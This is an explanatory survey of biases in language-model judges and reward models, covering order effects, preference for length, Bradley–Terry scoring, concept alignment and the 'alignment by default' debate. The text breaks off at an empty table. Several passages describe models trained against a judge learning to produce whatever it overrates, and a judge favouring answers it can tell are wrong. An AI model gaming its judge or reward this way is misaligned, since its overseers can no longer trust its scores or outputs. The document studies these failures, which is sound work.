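# Systematic biases of language-model judges and the gap between model and human concepts of quality

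## Language-model judges and the question of what they count as good

A language-model judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, compare versions of a model before release, and provide feedback for training newer models. People used to do this work, and a judge's verdict is still useful only to the extent that it matches what a careful person would say about the same answer.

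Language-model judges are known to change their verdicts with the order of the answers, and with length, formatting, confidence, flattery and claims of authority. Most of these are surface cues, which can change while the content of an answer stays the same. How to correct a bias depends on its cause. A judge that keeps choosing padded answers might have a different concept of quality from the people it stands in for, or it might have the same concept and fail to apply it. Some writers hold that the concepts themselves now hardly differ, because a model picks up human concepts by learning to predict a vast amount of human text. The biases are a good place to test that claim because they are cases where models and people appear to disagree.

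### How a judge reaches a verdict

The most common way to use a language model as a judge needs no special training. Someone writes a prompt, pastes in a question and one or two answers, and reads the verdict at the end of the model's reply. A few groups were already doing this when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their default prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It asks for a short explanation, then a fixed code for the winner or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the result.

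That prompt doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against depth. It also includes instructions to reward level of detail but ignore length, although more detailed answers are usually longer. The model therefore has to weigh the criteria using its own concept of quality, whatever that is.

Zheng and colleagues describe three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gets one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a model solution, which helps with mathematics. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 15 per question with six chatbots to 435 with thirty. Single-answer grading requires only one judgment per answer, but the scores may not reflect small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge is replaced.

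A reward model does a similar job without the prompt. Developers train it on human choices between answers so that it scores each answer, then train another model to produce answers that score highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this two-step process as the standard approach.

Since the raters supply choices and the developers want numbers, something has to convert the one into the other. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which applies to any contest between two competitors. In its original form, as *TODO* (2024) sets it out, each competitor has a positive strength λ, and the first beats the second with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the version that reward models use:

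$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, the form that appears in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the network until the scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

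Statisticians have shown that this procedure recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. "True" here means that the parameters describe whatever process produced the choices. Suppose that raters, faced with two equally good answers, choose the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer, and a reward model that learns this gap has fitted its data perfectly. The gap is the same whether the raters liked the extra length or were in a hurry.

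Changing the formula used to train a reward model does little to change what the model counts as good. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly and an ordinary classifier can learn to do so. This may well be right as engineering, but the classifier still learns the ranking from raters' choices.

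### What agreement with human votes measures

Zheng and colleagues built two tests of whether language-model judges agree with people. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and role-play. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 of the questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The team sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes the site collected in a month.

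"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement as the chance that two randomly picked judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly picked question. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result made the use of model judges respectable, because if a model agrees with people as often as people agree with one another, it seems that it can replace them with little loss.

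The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans excludes ties. When Zheng and colleagues include ties, and count as ties the cases where GPT-4's verdict changed after the answers were swapped, agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random guessing. The 85% figure covers 859 of the 1,343 votes, a little under two thirds. Agreement also depends on how unequal the models are, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, and a benchmark that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has many lopsided pairs.

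An average agreement rate also hides the pattern of a judge's errors. Two judges could each agree with people 85% of the time, with one making errors at random and the other making them whenever the worse answer is longer. A developer could use either for a rough ranking of chatbots. But if the developer trains a new model on the verdicts, the first judge's errors will only add noise, while with the second judge the model will learn to write long, bad answers.

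The human votes used for comparison are not fully reliable either. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

A human label is the choice or score that a rater recorded for an item, often quickly. A considered judgment is what people would say about an answer's quality after checking it and reflecting on the standard they are using. Nearly all the available data consists of labels, because they are cheap to collect. The 34% figure shows that labels and considered judgments differ often enough to matter, but it does not measure considered judgment, because a fluent explanation can sway a rater who was not mistaken, and a judgment from GPT-4 gives reasons for GPT-4's own choice.

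Zheng and colleagues also explain why they expect the method to work. They write that models like GPT-4 are often trained on human feedback and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". This is a claim about what the model has learned to value, and votes alone cannot establish it.

### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

Votes are a kind of behaviour, and behaviour shows what someone values only to an observer who knows how that person sees the situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turned this thought into a formal argument. They work with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program watches someone act and works backwards to the rewards that the person must be pursuing. The standard version uses Bayes' rule:

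$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here ζ (zeta) is the path the person took, R is a candidate set of rewards, and T is the set of rules that link each action to its consequences in the real world. To work out how likely a path is under given rewards, the program has to assume something about how people plan. People plan in a simplified picture of the world, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as T̃, but the usual assumption is that they plan well, or nearly so, using T. To correct for this, Rane and colleagues infer the rewards and the construal together.

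They also put a ceiling on the cost of leaving the construal out. Take the behaviour that a learner would adopt after modelling construals, and the behaviour that it would adopt after ignoring them, and compare how well each does on the real task. The gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

where γ (gamma) is the weight on future rewards, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the biggest difference, over all situations and actions, between the world's real consequences and the ones in the person's head. The multiplier in front grows fast: it is 2 when γ is 0.5, 90 when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore cost a great deal in a long task. It need not, since this is only an upper limit. For large misunderstandings the limit even exceeds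 any gap that could occur. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 20, and the formula passes 20 once the mismatch reaches about 0.22.

Their example illustrates the same point without algebra. Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is sometimes on an open street and sometimes in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice does not know that. An observer sees her go to the bakery once and to the fast-food place twice.

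To illustrate how the inference goes wrong, suppose that 95% of the time Alice picks the best of the options she believes she has, and that the observer starts with even odds on everything.

| What might be true of Alice | Chance of these three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
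| Prefers the bakery, does not know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Prefers fast food, does not know | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the doors can consider only the top two rows, and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who can consider all four rows concludes with about 90% confidence that she prefers the bakery. Both saw the same trips and did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree because the first observer lacks the idea of a door that Alice does not know about. More trips of the same sort would make the first observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

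Rane and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment in three grid mazes, with simulated walkers who either used or overlooked gaps in the obstacles. The two programs did about equally well on walkers who used the gaps. When walkers overlooked the gaps and could not reach their favourite goal, the program that modelled only rewards assigned high confidence to the wrong preference, while the one that also modelled construals inferred the right one. The team then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People seem to reason this way naturally, though not infallibly. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the program that modelled both rewards and construals and at 0.76 with the reward-only program, but those correlations rest on four scenarios.

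The case carries over easily to reward models. A rater in a hurry picks an answer that sounds sure of itself and is false. If the reward model cannot represent "the rater did not check", the remaining explanation is that the rater values sounding sure, so the formula adds points for it. The cases differ in that Alice had the incomplete picture, whereas a judge may itself lack a concept that the people it imitates have. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, covers that situation too. Its example is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its answers look fine as long as wolves appear in snow. The paper also compares a small child and an adult trying to share juice fairly. The child thinks that a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, so the two cannot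 agree on fair shares, even if both want to be fair.

### The argument that pretraining removes the problem

Unlike the maze programs, which started from nothing, a modern judge has already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The argument that pretraining already supplies the right concepts is older than language-model judges.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that any model that predicts the human world well enough must contain human values somewhere, because values help explain what people do. The values could still be hard to find and use, just as a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but offers no simple way to pick them out. Wentworth was impressed that real neural networks do offer one, since a single neuron, or one direction in the network's activity, can respond to trees. He explains this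 with the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. For a tree, the summary keeps the fact that it is a tree and drops the position of each molecule. Learners with limited capacity should therefore converge on the concept "tree", and Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values too.

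If so, the later training is easy, because a system that already contains a compact model of what people value can score well on human feedback by using that model. Wentworth gave this step only a 10 to 20% chance, even assuming the previous step holds, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

Wentworth's reason for the low figure also applies to judges. Any data about what humans want is at best a proxy for what they want. A learner can fit the data by using its model of human values, but it can fit the data better by modelling the process that collected them. For a reward model, that process is a person working through a queue of items on a screen. Wentworth hoped for data good enough to point the learner at human values but too noisy for it to work out the details of the collection process, and he conceded that such data may not exist. The field mostly tries to gather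 more labels instead, but if every rater favours longer answers, more votes teach the model that bias more precisely.

Wentworth later narrowed the claim as well. He explained that he endorses only the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, friends or freedom, are natural abstractions. He left open whether the values themselves are, and said the original essay had done a poor job of separating the two. He gave the narrower claim a probability of at least 85%. It offers much less support for using models to judge answers. Any good predictor of text may well learn the concepts of accuracy, clarity and relevance, but a model could learn them all correctly and still weigh them in a way no person would, for instance when deciding how much inaccuracy a reader should forgive for the sake of clarity.

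GPT-4's release in 2023 gave the argument a more practical form that needs no theory of abstractions. Earlier writing on AI risk had treated human values as hard to specify in a form that a machine could use. Now anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Proponents of this view argued that because the model evaluates outcomes on request, a usable, if imperfect, stand-in for human value now exists outside human minds. They did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. People who use a language model as a judge are relying on this stand-in.

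Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned that alignment would be difficult, replied that they had always expected a capable system to understand human values but doubted that it would act on them. Getting a model to predict what people value is a different task from getting it to prefer the same things. One critic argued that a program could also find out what is good by phoning a random person and asking, and that this would not count as progress on alignment.

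The reply's distinction between understanding and acting applies to judges too, on a smaller scale, because a model may represent that an answer is wrong and still return a verdict in its favour. The distinction can seem irrelevant here, since a judge's whole job is to say what is good. One participant in the debate made a similar point about GPT-4 in general, arguing that for a system that only produces text, predicting what people want and providing it are nearly the same thing. A judge as sensible as an average person is fine for settling a single comparison, but once developers train another model against it for thousands of steps, that model will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

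A second reply was that the two sides meant different things by "human values": either what people say they value when asked, or what they would value after long reflection, including on arguments and considerations nobody has thought of yet. GPT-4 plainly does well on the first. It is much harder to say whether it does well on the second, and some doubt that the second is even well defined. Human labels and considered judgments of a chatbot's answer differ in a similar way, but on a smaller scale. A considered judgment may take only ten minutes and a search engine, though most labels are made with less than that.

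*Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026), the most recent full statement of the optimistic view, argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior". Human text is full of evaluation, and to predict an apology or a complaint, a model has to learn what apologies and complaints are for. On this account, later training selects among standards the model already has. The essay cites a March 2026 comparison of base models with their later-trained versions on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. The base models predicted people better by almost ten to one in games of many rounds, but the later-trained versions did better in single-round games. These results suggest that models absorb a wide range of human conduct in pretraining and that later training narrows it, though predicting moves in a game is a different task from judging an essay.

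The main objection to the essay's argument is that a model that can reproduce every human standard has not settled on one, just as an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. The essay replies that the standards are at least available to later training, and concedes that models inherit the whole human range, including corner-cutting. For judges, this concession matters more than the rest of the argument. Human text contains careful reviews, but also the judgments of people who are impressed by long words. If pretraining gives models human concepts, it presumably gives them human shortcuts too, and a judge could then be biased because it resembles us.

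### Why a systematic error does not settle the matter

A regular, repeatable bias does not prove that a judge works with a different concept of quality. Two well-known cases from philosophy show why.

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor tells him this, the patient is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. The natural description is that he had a false belief about arthritis all along, and that he shared the concept with his doctor but misapplied it.

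Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. There the man's words would be correct and would express a different thought, although nothing inside him has changed. Some philosophers object that the patient has a private concept. But if Burge is even roughly right, what someone means depends partly on the community whose usage sets the standard for their words. A judge that calls a repetitive answer "more comprehensive" may therefore be using the word in our sense but misapplying it.

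The patient takes the doctor's correction as information about arthritis, as people do when they defer to a common standard. One can test a judge similarly by pointing out the repetition and asking again. But language models often give way to a confident user whether or not the user is right, so a judge's acceptance of a true correction is evidence that it defers to a common standard only if it also rejects a false one.

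The other case comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. All her past sums fit addition, but they also fit a rival rule, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that her past answers cannot make it true, because they agree with both rules.

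Mistakes make it harder to infer what someone means from her answers. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Anyone who infers her meaning from her answers alone has to conclude that she does not mean plus. To say that she means plus but gets it wrong, they must already have decided what she means on other grounds.

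A judge that gives credit for length raises the same problem. It may be applying the concept of quality with errors, or correctly applying a different concept that mixes quality and length. Its verdicts fit both descriptions, and so does a high rate of agreement with people. Agreement of 85% on MT-Bench questions does not prove a shared concept, just as correct answers to a run of small sums do not prove that someone means addition by "plus". Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles what anyone means, but researchers who study judges need not accept that. They can test the judge under different conditions, question the same model in another form, and examine its internal workings. The sceptic would correctly reply that this new evidence also admits strange interpretations, which is a reason to speak of the best explanation of a bias rather than proof.

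### Four readings of a bias

Suppose a tester takes a correct three-sentence answer and makes a second version that also restates each sentence in other words. The two versions are a counterfactual pair, which means they differ, by design, in a single feature. The judge picks the padded version, and does so reliably across hundreds of similar pairs. This result might mean four things.

A judge's preference for repetitive text might show a concept mismatch, a difference between what the judge counts as quality and what people count as quality. In that case, the judge detects the repetition and treats it as a merit. The preference should then persist when the judge reasons at length first, when the prompt describes good answers in other terms, and when a note points out that half the text is redundant. It should also be consistent, appearing in unfamiliar subjects and formats wherever the same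 supposed merit appears, just as a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them would mislabel other animals photographed in snow. Persistence without that consistency is weaker evidence of a mismatch, since a malfunction can persist too.

In a readout failure, the model has the information needed for the right verdict, but its verdict does not reflect it. Zheng and colleagues found a clear instance when they had GPT-4 judge two assistants' answers to a puzzle. In the puzzle, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. Both assistants answered "false". GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and picked the one with the clearer explanation. When given only the puzzle, GPT-4 correctly answered "true".

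They found the same thing with mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and 3 times when it solved the problem separately and was then shown its own solution as a reference. Neither change gave the model information it could not work out for itself, and this kind of improvement is the best behavioural sign of a readout failure. Researchers can also look for a readout failure with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If a probe can tell that the padded answer is no better but the model still rates it higher, the model had the information and its verdict did not reflect it. However, probes can also pick up information that the model carries and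 never uses.

A processing error is a fault in how the model handles its input that reflects no standard of quality. The main sign is a verdict that depends on something nobody could offer as a reason, such as which answer came first. Length, by contrast, is at least a candidate reason for preferring an answer. Other signs are that the bias changes direction between models or prompt wordings for no evident purpose, or that it disappears when the tester averages over different arrangements of the same material.

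The last possibility is a shared shortcut, a cue that sways both human raters and judges but that people would reject on reflection. To find one, researchers have to compare quick human ratings with careful ones. If hurried raters prefer the padded version and careful readers do not, the judge has reproduced a human shortcut. If careful readers also prefer it, people may really value some repetition, and the judge's preference would not be a bias. Most studies collect only quick labels, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

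One bias can also fit more than one of the descriptions, because training can turn one kind into another. Raters who are short of time use length as a stand-in for thoroughness. A reward model trained on their votes learns the same preference, but nothing in the votes identifies length as a stand-in. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the next model, and perhaps the next judge. By then, the raters' shortcut may have become part of what the model counts as good, with no careful reader left in the process to correct it.

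## When swapping the order of two answers changes the winner

An answer's position on the page is not part of anyone's concept of a good answer, so order effects are the clearest candidate for a processing error. Researchers can test for them by showing the judge two answers, swapping the order and asking again, then checking whether the judge picks the same answer or the same position.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having models judge pairs of answers in both orders. To get pairs that were similar in quality, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the reversals favoured the answer shown first, although the prompt told the judges to ignore order. When the team renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% and it began to lean towards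 the second answer, so it had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

Those models are long out of date, but one of GPT-4's reversals is still instructive. When it compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 said that whichever came first was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. Its stated standard stayed the same after the swap, but its judgment of which answer met that standard changed. A judge with an odd but stable concept of quality would have picked the same answer both times.

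### An audit of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used answer pairs from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench labels the objectively correct answer in each pair, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0.

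Position bias was measured by showing judges each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and computing |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer in the first slot. Each answer appears once in each slot, so differences in quality cancel out. An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the same slot scores 0.5.

The position-bias scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.192 means the judge picks the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125.

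Newer models were not reliably better. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. However, the team had switched off the models' reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so these scores may not describe the models as people normally use them. The audit used only one prompt template, and with it the judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, so a judge can be biased by answer order without being biased by length.

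### Why repeating a verdict proves little

Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in the audit, also had the highest test–retest reliability, which measures how well a judge's verdicts match its earlier verdicts on the same prompts. It scored 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. High reliability and high bias can occur together because repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

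Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found this order effect in 15 judges across more than 150,000 evaluations. They measured how often a judge repeats its choice on an identical prompt, how often it keeps its choice after a swap, and which answer position it favours. Even at temperature 1, which allows considerable randomness, GPT-4o repeated its choice almost every time on MT-Bench questions, but kept it after a swap only 76% of the time. Random guessing does not explain these reversals, because it would have produced low scores on both measures.

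A judge's average lean towards one slot can also hide how often its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria. Its position score counts +1 when the first slot wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. The mean was +0.14. Judges picked the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot in both orders 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept its verdict in only 68% of comparisons. Its leans towards each slot cancelled out in the average, and many of its other changes were between a winner and a tie.

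The lean was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06). It also varied by language, with scores of about +0.2 for English, Spanish and Norwegian pairs and below +0.1 for French, Hindi and Yoruba pairs. The differences between languages are harder to interpret than those between criteria. The judges applied all five criteria to the same pairs, but the language samples differ in size, in the mix of tasks and in the models that wrote the answers.

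The direction of the lean also varies, even for the same model. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used the summarisation benchmark SummEval, it picked the same slot in both orders for 300 pairs, and in 273 of them that was the second slot. Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no lean on MT-Bench but a clear lean towards the second slot on software development tasks. It is hard to think of a standard of quality that would favour the first answer in one task and the second in another.

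### What averaging over both orders can fix

The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the verdicts. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows what this achieves. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the model can include a term for order, an idea that goes back to the 1970s:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2+b)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores the judge implicitly gives the two answers, and b is its bias towards the answer shown first. Suppose b is 1 and answer X is actually better than answer Y. The table shows how often X wins, depending on how much higher the judge scores it than Y.

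| Gap the judge detects | X wins when shown first | X wins when shown second | Average | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |

In the top row, averaging removes the bias completely and leaves an average of 50%, because the judge cannot tell the answers apart. The average would also be 50% if X and Y were equally good, so checking whether the judge has missed a real difference requires pairs in which the better answer is already known.

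In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on pairs of answers from RewardBench in which one answer is better. A small model, Qwen-1.5-4B, picked the better answer 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% of the time when it came second, an average of 53%. The much larger Qwen-1.5-110B was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time, an average of 81%. Swapping the order is a good remedy for the larger model, which can usually tell which answer is better. It also corrects the smaller model's bias toward the second answer, but leaves its accuracy barely above chance.

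### Whether order effects reveal a vague concept of quality

Order matters most when the judge has little else to base its choice on. One could argue that this shows the judge's concept of quality is too vague to rank similar answers, so order decides between them.

There is good evidence that swapping the order changes the winner more often when the two answers are close in quality. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs that matched GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs that matched it with Claude-v1, a close rival. By subject, consistency was 86% for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. Shi and colleagues also found that consistency depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers.

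Their measure of the gap makes this relationship look stronger than it is, however. For each pair of models they compute an overall win rate,

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\left[C_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_t + C_I)\right]$$

where n is the number of comparisons, and C_w, C_t and C_I count the consistent wins, the consistent ties and the verdicts that changed after a swap. The quality gap is the distance between W and ½. A changed verdict counts as half a win for each side, so inconsistency itself pulls the gap towards zero. On MT-Bench, where Shi and colleagues did not let judges declare ties, a judge that was consistent on 40% of pairs could never show a gap above 0.2, even if one model's answers were far better. The comparison with LLaMA-13B doesn't have this problem, because it does not use the judge's verdicts to define the gap.

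The pattern is real, but it can arise without a vague concept. In the table above, the push towards the first slot is the same in every row, but the measured bias falls from 0.23 to 0.01 as the gap grows. Similarly, a pair of scales with one slightly heavy pan goes wrong only when the loads are nearly equal, even though weight is not a vague concept.

In PRIMEAPE, order effects were smallest for naturalness, which Mikhailov and colleagues count among their most subjective criteria, and largest for relevance, which asks whether an answer does what the user requested. We would expect the reverse if vague criteria caused order effects. Human annotators called ties at similar rates on the two criteria, 38% and 43%, so the answers were probably not much closer in relevance than in naturalness.

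The JudgeBench results also count against vagueness as the explanation. JudgeBench items test objective correctness, yet the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.077 to 0.253. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed best with the JudgeBench labels, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench. Order seems to decide the verdict when a judge can't work out which answer is right, however clear the standard is. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and reversals across eight judges, though on a single set of 419 pairs. Even their better judges had the bias, with MiniMax-M2.7 changing 14.7% of its verdicts.

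The objection is partly right. When two essays are about equally good, people's own standard may not rank them, and the right verdict is a tie. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always called a tie when the two answers were identical, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges call ties far less often than people do. If a judge picks a winner between two equally good answers, even a small bias towards one position is enough to decide the verdict.

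### Where the asymmetry comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. In nearly all current models it is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first answer can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The network also needs position encoding, which marks where each token stands. The most common scheme makes attention depend on the distance between tokens and tends to favour nearby text. Wang and colleagues identify causal attention and position encoding as the only two operations in the network that can make the result depend on order.

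Causal attention favours early text even when every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In a three-token text, after one layer of the network, the second token is an even mixture of the first two tokens, and the third is an even mixture of all three. The next layer combines these mixtures, so the third token then draws about 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified network the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text means.

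Real models do not go that far. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) explain this by adding residual connections to the theory. These connections carry each token's own information forward alongside the attention step, and they favour recent text, as position encoding does. As a result, the beginning and end of the input count for more than the middle in many models. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, their version of the theory cut the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

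We can't predict from this which answer will win. The first token is normally part of the instructions, not either answer, and a judge may notice more mistakes in a passage that influences it more. Wang and colleagues found that larger models tended to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second, although all of them have the same two order-dependent operations, so training must matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that order also affected six judges when they scored a single text, because their scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores.

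Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by letting each answer attend to the other and having the model assign positions by the answers' relevance to each other instead of their order in the prompt. This makes the verdict provably the same in both orders, without retraining. Accuracy on RewardBench rose for eight of nine models compared with a randomly shuffled order, whereas it should have fallen if order had been part of how these judges recognise quality.

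The size of the improvement is doubtful because several models scored lower in the shuffled run than in either fixed order, when their scores should have fallen between the two. Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, which is a fairer baseline, Llama-3-70B's gain on reasoning questions shrinks from 8.7 points to about 3.5, and Llama-3-8B's from 8.1 to about 0.2. The method therefore made the smaller model's verdicts stable but hardly more accurate.

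### Order effects in people

The order of answers can also affect human judgments. *JudgeLM* (2023) cites studies of position bias in human decisions going back to 1984. In PRIMEAPE, human annotators who did not call a tie preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. This resembles the judges' lean, but a single annotator labelled each pair, so the A answers may have been better. If the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, also favoured the A answers, better answers would be the likelier explanation.

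Even if people do have a position bias, judges may not have learned theirs from it. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it has no position to favour, and if raters see the answers in random order, their bias only adds noise to its training data. A judge trained directly on pairwise votes could learn the bias, but a bias copied from people would not easily explain why GPT-4o-mini favours one position in PRIMEAPE and the other on summaries. People can also reread the first answer after seeing the second and understand it differently. A model with causal attention can look back at the first answer while it writes its verdict, but it computed its representation of that answer before it had seen the second.

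## Preference for long answers, and its reversal

Unlike an answer's position, its length can be a good reason to prefer it, because a longer answer may include a step or an example that a shorter one leaves out. A judge that usually picks the longer of two answers may therefore be judging well. Calling this preference a bias requires evidence that the judge rewards words that add nothing, or that it rewards useful detail more than people do.

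### A leaderboard that rewarded wordiness

The problem became obvious with AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from 2023. It uses 805 instructions of the kind people gave to Alpaca, an early chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

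The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because human raters had shown a similar preference in the data they looked at. That was sensible for a tool meant for developing one chatbot, but on a public leaderboard developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by adding one line to the prompt that asked the tested model either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained the necessary information. The figures in brackets are the win rates after their correction for length.

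| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
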